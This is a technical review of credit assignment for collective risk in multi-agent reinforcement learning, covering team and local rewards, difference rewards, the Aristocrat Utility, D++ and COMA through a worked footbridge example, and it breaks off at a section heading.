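# Credit Assignment for Collective Risk in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

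## Shared outcomes, individual learners and collective risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several agents acting in the same environment, such as robots in a warehouse, traffic signals in a city or language models working on one task. These agents often share one outcome, such as whether the warehouse ships its orders on time. Each agent still has to adjust its own behaviour, so it needs its own numerical signal to learn from. Credit assignment is the problem of deriving these individual signals from the shared outcome.

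Most research on credit assignment concerns shared rewards. Shared harm raises the same problem with the sign reversed and adds some difficulties, because a team can do damage that none of its members would have done alone.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a transition rule, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. A state $s$ is a full description of the environment at one moment. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, and the list of these actions, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, is the joint action. The transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state.

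A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for choosing. It assigns a probability to each action, given the state or, more realistically, given whatever part of the state the agent can observe. The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy $\pi$. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_i = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)$$

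In the fully cooperative version of the game, all agents share a reward function. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, call this arguably the most studied case. The reward depends on the joint action, so an agent can behave identically in two runs and receive very different returns.

Designers must also decide how much each agent may know during training and execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts existing methods into three types: centralised training and execution, decentralised training and execution, and centralised training for decentralised execution, which is the most common. Centralised training usually takes place in a simulator. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains that the learning algorithm can then use any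 information that agents will lack during execution, including each other's policies. Many such algorithms train a critic, a function that estimates the return from the state and the joint action, $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The policies take only local observations as input, and the critic is not used after training, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

This matters for credit assignment because the individual signals are needed only during training. It may be impossible to work out on a warehouse floor what would have happened without one of the robots, but quite feasible in a simulator.

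### Which agent, and which moment

When a team of robots wins a football match, we can ask which player was responsible for the win and which of that player's moves mattered. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, call the first question structural credit assignment and the second temporal credit assignment. A single program playing checkers faces only the temporal question.

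Crediting moments and crediting team members are closely related mathematically. Agogino and Tumer recast a single agent's long decision problem as a one-step game among many small agents, one for each state, and show that familiar methods for crediting moments then become methods for crediting team members. Some newer algorithms do both at once. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) takes a reward that arrives only at the end of a run and multiplies it by two learned weights, one for the time step and one for the agent, so each agent gets its own reward at each step.

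*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, points out that teams of language models also need credit assigned both over time and among agents. The two are hard to separate in a pipeline, because a change to an early agent alters the material that every later agent works on. *COSAC* (2026) starts from this difficulty. The subject here is structural credit, meaning credit among agents, and timing comes in only where it affects how that credit is assigned.

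### The team outcome as everyone's signal

A credit signal is the reward or cost that an individual agent learns from. The simplest choice is to give every agent the team's outcome. This signal is aligned, which means that a change in one agent's action improves that agent's signal exactly when it improves the team outcome. The original papers call this property factoredness. It holds here because the signal and the team outcome are the same number.

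The shared reward also depends on every other agent's behaviour. Agogino and Tumer describe a low signal-to-noise ratio that gets steadily worse as the system grows. They use "learnability" to mean how strongly a signal responds to an agent's own action compared with the actions of all the other agents.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give an approximate formula for the noise. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust it. With $N$ agents on a shared return, the variance of one agent's estimate is roughly

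$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

where the first term comes from the agent's own experimenting and the second from everybody else's. Yang and Liu measured this in a one-step congestion game, in which each agent sends one unit of demand to one of $N$ resources and all share the cost of overloading. The variance went from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. That is a 640-fold rise for 300 times as many agents, somewhat steeper than the formula suggests, perhaps because the number of resources grows along with the number of agents.

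The noise seems to hurt learning well before that scale. In Yang and Liu's job-scheduling task, a standard method that learns from the shared return did about as well as their own method when there were two agents. With ten agents, it scored −29.4 and theirs scored −9.7, where closer to zero is better. Their method also used an engineering model of the system, so noise may not account for the whole gap.

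Even a noiseless team signal has a limit, because one number can carry only so much information. In 2005 Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with a very small game. Each of $n$ agents has two actions, one right and one wrong, and after each trial the learner sees only the fraction of agents that chose right. That fraction has $n+1$ possible values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records, and a deterministic learner can arrive at no more than that many different answers. But there are $2^n$ possible answer keys. With too few trials some key must defeat the learner, and the proof puts the minimum at about $0.32\,n/\log(n+1)$ trials. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights the formula gives roughly 2,800 trials. (The paper's own illustration, on the order of 100,000 days, leaves out the constant and the logarithm.)

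Rare outcomes make learning difficult in another way. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) analyse a simple cooperative game with sparse rewards and find that the chance of a learning step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient also falls, because the agents mostly get no signal, so low variance here doesn't mean that they are learning well. Agents that have to learn from rare accidents are likely to face the same problem.

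### Local rewards

The opposite choice is to reward each agent only for local outcomes. A traffic signal, for example, could learn only from the queue at its own junction. Bagnell and Ng show that if the learner sees every agent's separate reward, the number of trials it needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The result assumes that each agent directly influences few neighbours and that exploration covers every local situation often enough.

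The learner in Bagnell and Ng's proof collects all the local rewards, builds a model from them and then looks for the joint policy with the highest total reward. No agent maximises its own local reward. Bagnell and Ng did test agents that do this, in an experiment with a network of computers that fail and need rebooting. These agents learned much faster than agents trained on the global reward, but they note that nothing guarantees this method will reach the best policy for the team.

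Du and colleagues use football to show how individual rewards can harm a team. Players who share the aim of winning will pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring. If the club pays each player per goal, some will shoot when they should pass. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player has a clear incentive that ruins the team. Traffic signals can create a similar conflict without any sabotage, because a signal that quickly clears the queue at its own junction may only move the jam to the next one. In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer warn that agents in simulated exploration can do very well by their own measure while the system as a whole does badly.

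Measured results are less dramatic. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) ran two common algorithms on six foraging scenarios, with local rewards and with a team reward. The algorithm with a central critic scored 0.58 on local rewards and 0.77 on the team reward. The one without a central critic scored nearly the same on both, 0.66 and 0.68. In a separate navigation task, the team reward worked well for small teams but fell behind local rewards as the team grew. Since neither reward is better in every case, much of the work on credit assignment looks for a signal that is aligned with the team outcome but shows each agent the effect of its own actions more clearly than the team reward does. The best-known candidate, the difference reward, is the team outcome minus what that outcome would have been if one agent had taken a default action.

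### Three forms of collective risk

A shared cost $C$ is a single number measuring harm or constraint violation by the team as a whole. It depends on the joint policy and on chance, so it can vary between runs of the same team. Collective risk summarizes the distribution of $C$. The choice of summary matters because two teams can have the same mean cost but different worst cases. For example, Team A might have a cost of 1 in every run, while Team B has a cost of 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one.

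| Form of collective risk | Definition | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shared cost | $E[C]$ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of crossing a threshold (here 50) | $P(C \ge 50)$ | 0 | 1% |
| Tail severity | average of $C$ in the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 100 |

All three appear in the literature on safe reinforcement learning, usually as quantities to keep below a limit during training. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that a probability of failure can be written as an expected cost. If entering a failure state has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the probability of failure, apart from discounting. A credit signal built for expected costs can therefore also be used for failure probabilities. Researchers usually measure tail severity by conditional value-at-risk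 (CVaR), the average loss in a given worst fraction of outcomes. Tail severity does not generally fit this linear scheme and needs specialised algorithms.

### How harm grows with the number of agents

Credit also depends on how the separate actions combine into harm. Sometimes their effects add up. If $C$ is the total time drivers spend waiting, and each signal affects only its own junction, then each signal has its own share of the delay, and the shares sum to $C$.

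Other harms appear only above a threshold. Several controllers may each put extra load on the same power line, which does no damage until the total exceeds the line's capacity and the line trips, cutting power to a district. Kushwaha and colleagues list blackouts among their examples of failure events, along with exceeded pressure limits in chemical plants, where a single breach may be enough to cause an explosion.

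Harm can also level off as more agents take the same risk. Suppose several agents each send the same confidential file over an insecure channel, an interceptor has a 50% chance of catching each copy, and the team loses 12 if any copy is caught. The expected loss is 6 with one sender, 9 with two, 10.5 with three and 11.25 with four. Each additional sender is as careless as the previous one but adds half as much expected loss.

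A device from *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps to show why the shape matters. That paper writes the team reward as a sum over subsets of agents, where the term for a subset is reward that only those agents acting together can obtain. The same bookkeeping works for costs if negative terms are allowed. For two agents:

$$C = c_1 + c_2 + c_{12}$$

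When harm is additive, the joint term $c_{12}$ is zero. If a loss of 12 occurs only when both agents act, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are zero and $c_{12}$ is 12. For the two leaked files, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are each 6 and $c_{12}$ is −3. The joint term belongs to neither agent, so any rule that assigns individual costs must either include it in at least one agent's cost or leave it out.

### The shortcut example

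A small example will serve for comparing such rules. Four delivery robots each choose, at the same moment and without seeing the others' choices, between a long route and a shortcut over an old footbridge. If at least $m$ of them take the shortcut, the bridge gives way and the team loses 12. Otherwise it loses nothing. With $k$ for the number of robots on the bridge,

$$C = \begin{cases} 12 & \text{if } k \ge m \\ 0 & \text{if } k < m \end{cases}$$

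The threshold $m$ can be anything from 1 to 4. To work out what a robot contributed, we replace its action with the default action, which is the long route.

The risk is collective in that the danger of one robot's habit depends on the habits of the other three. Suppose $m = 3$ and each robot takes the shortcut independently with probability 0.1. The bridge then fails in 0.37% of runs, for an expected loss of about 0.04. If every robot doubles its rate to 0.2, the failure rate rises more than sevenfold, to 2.7%.

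What should each robot's own cost be? There are four things to ask of any proposed answer.

Does it point the agent the right way? This is alignment, restated for costs. Write $c_i$ for agent $i$'s individual cost, and let $a$ and $a'$ be two joint actions that differ only in what agent $i$ does. Then the requirement is

$$c_i(a) \le c_i(a') \iff C(a) \le C(a')$$

A learnable reward lets a robot detect the effect of its own choice among the effects of three others, from a realistic number of runs. Some compromise is usually necessary because, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a system cannot in general be factored and also have infinite learnability for all its agents.

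With the team signal, the individual costs do not sum to the total. When the bridge falls, four robots each receive a cost of 12, which makes 48 for a loss of 12. This does not obviously harm learning, but it matters more when someone wants to split a fixed safety budget among the agents or settle who pays. In TAR², Kapoor and colleagues required the individual rewards to sum to the team reward, and did this by making the weights add up to one. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues revised this work in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which keeps the requirement but no longer relies on the learned model to meet it. A network learns unnormalised contribution scores, and a separate, fixed normalisation step then makes the individual rewards sum to the team reward. They criticise some earlier methods for guarantees that hold only as far as a learned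 model predicts the team reward accurately.

The team signal also penalises agents that made no difference to the outcome. An agent's marginal contribution is the change in the team outcome when its behaviour changes and the others' stays fixed. By this measure, a robot's individual penalty should be zero if replacing its action with the long route leaves $C$ unchanged. This is true of any robot that already took the long route, yet the team signal gives it a penalty of 12 whenever the bridge falls. That penalty adds noise to the robot's learning signal, but it does not push the robot towards the bridge, because it would have been at least as large had the robot gone there.

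## Difference rewards: comparing what happened with what would have happened

A robot that kept off the bridge would escape that undeserved penalty if its signal compared two outcomes: the real one, and the one that would have followed had the robot done something else. The difference reward makes this comparison. Write $G(a)$ for the team outcome under the joint action $a$, $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $d_i$ for agent $i$'s default action. Then

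$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, d_i)$$

For harm, the shared cost $C$ replaces $G$, which gives a difference cost that the agent tries to keep low. A robot on the long route has already taken the default, so the two terms are equal and its difference cost is zero.

Difference rewards come from work at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, observe that most sciences of large systems reason forwards, from the rules the parts follow to the behaviour of the whole. They wanted to work backwards, from a good collective result to individual rewards that would lead learning agents to it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call one such reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been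 like without him.

### Why it is aligned

Suppose $a$ and $a'$ differ only in agent $i$'s action. The other agents' actions are the same in both, so the subtracted term is the same in both and cancels:

$$D_i(a) - D_i(a') = G(a) - G(a')$$

Any change of action therefore changes the agent's own reward by exactly as much as it changes the team's. The proof holds for any $G$, including one with many thresholds. It does assume that the default does not depend on the action the agent actually took, a condition that Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) state explicitly in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*. A default of "the same trip at half speed" would violate this condition, because the subtracted term would change with the trip.

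The comparison is harder over time because an action now can change what other agents do later. If a robot causes a traffic jam, and we replace the robot's move but leave the jam in place, the subtracted term still depends on what the robot did and the proof no longer works. Wolpert and colleagues deal with this by replacing everything the agent influenced with fixed values. The resulting history might never occur in the real system, which they count as a strength because nobody has to work out how events would really have unfolded. But the designer does have to know what the agent influenced. If the agent influenced everything, nothing about the other agents is left to subtract, and the signal reduces to the team outcome, as Agogino and Tumer point out in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*.

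### What the subtraction removes

The team outcome is aligned too, so the case for difference rewards rests on learnability. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* defines this as a ratio of signal to noise. In slightly simplified form, for a credit signal $U_i$ and two actions $x$ and $y$,

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{\big|\,E[U_i \mid x] - E[U_i \mid y]\,\big|}{\sqrt{\text{average of } \mathrm{Var}(U_i \mid a_i) \text{ over } i\text{'s actions}}}$$

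The numerator is how much the agent's choice matters on average. The denominator is how much the signal varies for other reasons, mostly what the other agents do. The number of runs an agent needs to tell two actions apart grows roughly as $1/\Lambda_i^2$.

Subtraction works best when the agents' effects are additive. If $G$ is a sum of separate terms, one per agent, then every term except agent $i$'s appears in both $G(a)$ and $G(a_{-i}, d_i)$ and cancels, so the other agents add no noise to agent $i$'s reward. When effects interact, the cancellation is only partial. Wolpert and colleagues prove that the gain is large when replacing one agent barely changes how the team outcome depends on the others, which is more likely in a large team because each agent plays a small part.

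They tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. The total enjoyment on a night is highest with six visitors and low when the bar is empty or packed. Seven nights of six visitors would need only 42 agents, so the best arrangement sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh. Agents that learned from the difference reward, with staying at home as the default, found this arrangement. Agents that learned from the team reward also found it, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In an easier version where only one night counted, the team-reward agents took five times as long as the difference-reward agents.

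Wolpert and colleagues also tried splitting each night's enjoyment equally among those who came. These shares add up to the team reward but are not aligned with it, and the team's results got worse as the agents learned. After 2,000 weeks, the average weekly reward was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares.

Later work found similar gains in less artificial settings. Agogino and Tumer trained simulated planetary rovers to observe scattered targets. Rovers that learned from difference rewards did up to 400% better than those that learned from the team's score, and the advantage grew with more rovers and with noisier sensors.

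### A fixed default or an average

The Wonderful Life Utility uses one fixed default. Its main rival, the Aristocrat Utility, subtracts an average over all the actions that the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely its policy $\pi_i$ was to choose each one:

$$AU_i(a) = G(a) - \sum_x \pi_i(x)\, G(a_{-i}, x)$$

This is aligned for the same reason as before: with the policy held fixed, the average doesn't depend on which action the agent took this time. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also reports that, under mild approximations, the average gives the highest learnability of any difference reward.

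The bridge makes the gain easy to see. Suppose the bridge fails when two or more robots are on it ($m = 2$), and every robot takes the shortcut half the time. From the point of view of one robot:

| Cost signal | Gap between the two routes | Noise | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team cost | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.88 |
| Difference cost, long route as default | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.10 |
| Difference cost, average as default | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.55 |

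The gap is 4.5 in every row, as alignment requires, and only the noise changes. With the long route as the default, the only noisy runs are those on the shortcut, where the robot receives either 12 or 0. Using the average as the default spreads the noise over both routes, so the robot receives either 6 or 0 for the shortcut and either −6 or 0 for the long route. A robot that learns from the team cost would need about three times as many runs as one that learns with the average as the default.

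The Aristocrat Utility is circular because its average depends on the agent's current probabilities, which change as soon as the agent starts learning from the utility. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, avoided this by using a fixed default that roughly imitates the average. They compared three defaults in the bar problem: staying at home, attending every night, and making one-seventh of a visit each night, which no real agent could do but the formula for $G$ accepts. The fractional visit led quickly to the best arrangement. Staying at home did quite well, but always worse than the fractional visit. Attending every night did badly when real agents chose only a few nights a week, but caught up when they chose six out of seven, where it nearly matches the average. The fractional visit requires attendance figures for all seven nights, whereas staying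 at home requires only the figure for the agent's own night.

The imperfect-objects experiment shows how much the choice of reward can matter. A designer has a box of measuring devices, each with its own fixed error, and wants a subset whose errors average as close to zero as possible. One simple learning agent per device decides whether that device is in or out. Tumer and Wolpert ran 100 agents for 200 steps on 20 boxes, 50 times each, so every point on their graph averages 1,000 runs. Agents with the team reward struggled to learn. Those with the Aristocrat Utility did best, and a greedy search, which tries random changes and keeps any improvement, came in between. The gap widened with more devices, and with 1,000 devices the Aristocrat agents did up to twenty times better than the search.

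The twentyfold advantage is impressive, but greedy search is a weak baseline, and 200 steps are too few for slower methods such as simulated annealing. The comparison with choosing devices at random is perhaps more informative. Random choice improves as the box gets bigger, and only the Aristocrat agents improved faster than that. Agents with a fixed default did not, so a fixed default can miss much of the available gain.

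*COSAC* adapts the averaging idea to language models that answer in sequence. On ten multiple-choice questions, it outperformed the alternatives under every reward tested. Its advantage was largest when the team scored only for agreeing on the correct answer, a condition that makes each agent's contribution depend heavily on the others.

### Choosing a default when the outcome is harm

For learning, any fixed default leaves the agent with the same preferences among its actions, so the designer can choose the one that gives the least noise. The choice of default matters more when someone uses the difference cost to measure how much harm an agent caused, for example to count that harm against a safety budget.

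Comparing with the agent's absence works for a robot that only adds weight to a bridge, but it gives odd results for an agent whose job is to prevent harm. Suppose a fifth robot inspects the bridge every morning and closes it when it finds cracks. Without this robot the bridge would fall more often, so its difference cost is negative on average, even if it misses half the cracks. The robot could lower its difference cost further by inspecting more carefully, but the negative value makes it look good for safety despite its negligence.

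Removing an agent also puts the rest of the team in situations it has never encountered. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several models each report on one region of an image and another model writes the final report. To compute a difference reward, the researchers deleted one regional report and regenerated the final one. They warn that the result partly measures how well the final model handles an unfamiliar gap in its input. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes agents in the same way, and presumably faces the same problem wherever agents depend on each other's text. Some pipelines stop working entirely when a middle agent is removed. For this reason, *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) offers an alternative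 to removal that averages over what the agent would normally have produced, as the Aristocrat Utility does.

Inaction avoids the gap but isn't always harmless. A robot that stops halfway across the bridge still adds to its load, and a delivery drone that does nothing in midair will crash.

Comparing an agent with its own usual behaviour is excellent for learning but nearly useless for measuring how much each agent contributes to the harm. Suppose a robot uses the shortcut 90% of the time, and consider only runs where its choice decides whether the bridge falls. If it takes the shortcut, its cost is 12 minus the average of 10.8, which is 1.2. If it takes the long route, its cost is −10.8. Weighted by how often the robot makes each choice, these costs sum to exactly zero. The same is true of any agent, because the signal compares each agent with its own average, so a reckless robot and a careful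 one would both have a mean cost of zero.

The remaining option is to use the agent's safest action, given what the others did, as the default. This default may vary with the others' actions but not with the agent's own, so it preserves alignment. The difference cost is then never negative, and it measures the harm the agent could have avoided by changing only its own action. The safest action can be hard to identify. Braking is usually the safest thing a car can do, but it may not be if another car is following too closely. On the footbridge, the long route is always safest, so it serves as the default below.

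### Threshold harm and the pivotal robot

Suppose the bridge fails at three robots ($m = 3$) and exactly three take the shortcut. If any one of them took the long route instead, only two would remain and the bridge would hold, so each of the three has a difference cost of 12. These costs sum to 36, which overcounts the loss of 12 but is less than the team signal's 48.

If the threshold is lowered to two and the same three robots stay where they are, the bridge still collapses when any one of them is removed. Each robot's difference cost is therefore zero, and the costs sum to zero even though the team has lost 12.

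Other systems have the same blind spot. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three language-model agents that all produce the same perfect answer. Removing any one leaves the team's score unchanged, so every agent gets zero credit for a success. *MeClear* (2026) proves a general version for harm. Its subject is the stored memories of a single language-model agent, but the argument carries over to team members. If any one of a group of memories is enough to trigger a penalty, deleting one never lifts it, so each memory scores zero however large the group. (Rules that divide the whole loss among the agents, such as the Shapley value, avoid these zeros.)

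*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* proves that any fixed number can describe an agent's contribution in all circumstances only if the agents don't interact. For example, a robot on the bridge adds 12 to the cost if one other robot is there and nothing if two are, so no single number can describe its contribution in both cases.

An agent is pivotal if changing its action alone would change whether the harm occurs. With $m = 2$, a robot that takes the shortcut is pivotal when exactly one of the other three does too. If each of those three takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its expected difference cost is the loss times the chance of being pivotal:

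$$12 \times 3p(1-p)^2$$

| $p$ | Chance the bridge falls if this robot joins | Chance if it stays off | Expected difference cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 2.92 |
| 1/3 | 70.4% | 25.9% | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 4.50 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 0.32 |

The expected cost rises as the bridge becomes more dangerous, peaks when the other robots take the shortcut a third of the time, and then falls as collapse becomes almost certain. It is about the same for a robot that joins a very careful team (0.35) as for one that joins a very reckless team (0.32). Both figures correctly measure what one robot could change by itself, but 0.32 is badly misleading as an indication of how much danger the team is in.

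The signal at $p = 0.9$ is also hard to learn from. If the robot tries each route half the time, the learnability of its difference cost is 0.24, compared with 0.23 for the team cost, so the subtraction barely helps. The robot would need roughly twenty times as many runs as at $p = 0.5$ to notice that the shortcut is worse. The signal weakens far more in larger teams. With 100 robots, a threshold of 50 and $p = 0.9$, the chance that any given robot is pivotal is about 3 in $10^{24}$, which is too small to detect with any practical amount of training.

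### Flat for every aligned signal

A different aligned signal would not fix this. Suppose agent $i$ changes its action without changing the harm, so that $C(a) = C(a')$. Every aligned cost ranks the two actions as $C$ does, so $c_i(a) = c_i(a')$ as well. Multiplying the signal by a positive number makes a difference only in runs where the agent is pivotal.

This follows from the definition of alignment, which, as Wolpert and colleagues stress, concerns changes by one agent at a time. With $m = 2$ and all four robots on the bridge, no robot can improve anything by leaving alone. Three have to leave in the same run. If each leaves at random 10% of the time, that happens in 0.37% of runs, or about once in 270. The three that left then get a useful signal, since any one of them would have brought the bridge down by going back.

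A reward that is only partly flat can still cause trouble. Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, had 100 simulated tourists spread themselves over six sections of a beach, each with room for six. The best arrangement, which resembles the one for the bar, puts six tourists in each of five sections and 70 in the last, for a team reward of 11.04. Difference rewards did better than both local rewards and the team reward but never reached 11.04, while a reward that treated groups of sections as units did.

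Part of the explanation may be that the team reward is nearly flat. Suppose four sections hold six tourists each and the other two hold 38 each. The team reward is then about 8.96. It would be much higher if one of the crowded sections emptied into the other until six people were left, but the first tourist to make that move raises it by only about 0.001. Any aligned signal would have to guide the tourists along that very gentle slope despite the noise from everyone else's exploring.

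### Changing several agents at once

One way off a flat region is to ask what would have happened if more than one agent had acted differently. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, did this for tasks that need several robots at once. In their main test, 12 robots explore an area with 10 targets, and a target counts only when three robots observe it together, or six in a harder version. A lone robot at a target earns nothing, and removing it changes nothing, so its difference reward is zero even though it has done its part. D++ adds imaginary copies of the robot:

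$$D^{++}_i(n) = \frac{G(a \text{ with } n \text{ extra copies of } i) - G(a)}{n}$$

If a target needs three observers, a robot alone there needs two copies of itself and receives half the target's value. *The Power of Suggestion*, by Zerbel and Tumer, explains that dividing by $n$, the number of copies, lets a robot distinguish a target that lacks one observer from one that lacks five. D++ adds copies until a reward appears, and the robot keeps its ordinary difference reward if that is higher. The robot needs both rewards because D++ gives no guidance once enough robots have gathered. In experiments by Rahmattalabi and colleagues, D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward.

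Dixit, Airiau and Tumer (2020), in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models*, note that computing D++ requires a formula for the team reward and several evaluations per agent at every learning step. Ordinary difference rewards also need the outcome of a situation that never happened, though only one per agent, and *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes learned estimates as the usual substitute that needs less computation. The copies of an agent that D++ adds are also the wrong partners when a target needs several kinds of robot. In the 2019 experiments by Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, robots that used standard D++ failed to coordinate in mixed teams. Robots that learned which kinds of partner to add beat those that picked kinds at random by over 40%.

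All these experiments concern a benefit that too few agents are pursuing. When applied to harm, the copies produce a penalty for near misses. With $m = 3$ and one robot on the bridge, adding two copies would bring it down, so the robot's penalty is $12/2 = 6$ although the bridge is still standing. But the published rule would discard this penalty because it keeps the higher of two rewards, and with harm counted as negative reward, −6 is lower than the ordinary difference reward of zero. A designer who wanted to penalize near misses would have to reverse the rule and keep the larger penalty.

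Adding copies of a robot also doesn't help in the worse case, where the bridge has fallen and no robot is pivotal, because more weight changes nothing on a collapsed bridge. The useful comparison there removes several robots. Zerbel and Tumer point out that the D++ formula with $n = -1$ gives the ordinary difference reward. The obvious next step is $n = -2$. With $m = 2$ and three robots on the bridge, removing a robot and one companion saves the bridge, so each robot's cost is $12/2 = 6$ instead of zero. By the argument above, such a signal can't be aligned. A robot that leaves alone cuts its own cost from 6 to 0 while the bridge still falls. This incentive is useful if the other robots receive it too and also leave. If they stay, the robot has given up a quicker delivery without preventing the collapse.

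Another approach is to make coordinated discoveries more likely. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) adds a bonus that favours coordinated exploration. The bonus produced larger gains in the harder setting, which had a single target and a team reward of either 0 or 1, than in the setting with two targets.

### Equilibria that need tight coordination

Difference rewards may still help agents keep a good joint action that currently looks bad. Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, studied this for two agents using replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. At each step, the model multiplies an action's probability by the ratio of its payoff to the agent's average payoff, so actions that do better than average become more likely. Colby and Tumer's difference payoff subtracts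 the average over the agent's own actions, then adds the largest payoff in the game to keep every payoff positive. They prove that if the best action currently earns less than the average, its probability at the next step is higher with difference payoffs than with team payoffs.

Two robots can each take a long route or a shortcut over a bridge that collapses under even one robot. The team's reward is 10 if both take the long route, 4 if both take the shortcut, since the deliveries are quick but the bridge is lost, and 0 if they split up. If each robot currently takes the long route 20% of the time, the average team reward is 2 for a robot that takes the long route and 3.2 for one that takes the shortcut, because the other robot usually takes the shortcut. One learning step with team rewards lowers the probability of the long route from 20% to 13.5%, while one with difference rewards lowers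 it only to 18.1%.

The long route's share still falls, though. Colby and Tumer also prove that difference payoffs don't change the ranking of the actions or the equilibria of the game, so an action that is declining under the team payoff also declines under the difference payoff. Only the speed changes, and the counterfactual seems to have little to do with that. The constant that keeps the payoffs positive makes all actions look more alike, which slows learning. If we add 10 to every team payoff and subtract nothing, the long route's share falls to 18.5%, which is slightly better than with difference payoffs. Slower learning leaves more time for the other robot to try the long route, but neither robot's signal favours that route until the other takes it more than about 29% of the time.

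## Estimating an agent's contribution by learned models and by re-running the team

Every difference reward includes an outcome that nobody observed, because a real team produces only one outcome per run. This problem is easy to miss in the footbridge example, where anyone who knows the threshold can work out what would have happened with one fewer robot. A designer can compute the unobserved outcome with a formula for the team outcome or a simulator that can return to any earlier moment. Without either, the designer has to estimate it.

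One way to estimate an agent's contribution is to fit a model to past runs and use it to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The other is to return to the moment of the decision, change that agent's action and re-run the team from there. Re-running is rarely possible with physical robots, so the early methods relied on models. It is often possible with teams of language models, because much of what they act on is text that a computer can store and feed back to them.

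### COMA: a critic in place of the missing outcome

In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) worked on battles in StarCraft, a strategy game that cannot be returned to an exact earlier state. Their method, COMA, trains a central critic $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return if the agents keep following their current policies after this step.

Training repeats the same few steps. The agents play some battles, and the critic's estimates move towards the rewards that followed. For each agent, COMA then takes the critic's estimate for what the team really did and subtracts an average over everything that agent might have done, with the other agents' actions unchanged:

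$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_x \pi_i(x \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, x))$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. The agent makes an action more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The formula is the Aristocrat Utility with $Q$ in place of $G$. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a difference computed from a learned critic rather than from a model of the environment. With $Q$, an agent's contribution also includes its effect on later rewards, so a robot can be penalized for a traffic jam that its move causes ten steps later. The formula holds the other agents' actions fixed only for the current step, after which those agents respond to the new situation.

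The average could require a lot of computation. With five agents and ten actions each, a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of the agent's own ten actions, so one pass through the network gives every number in the formula.

### Why the baseline does not bias learning

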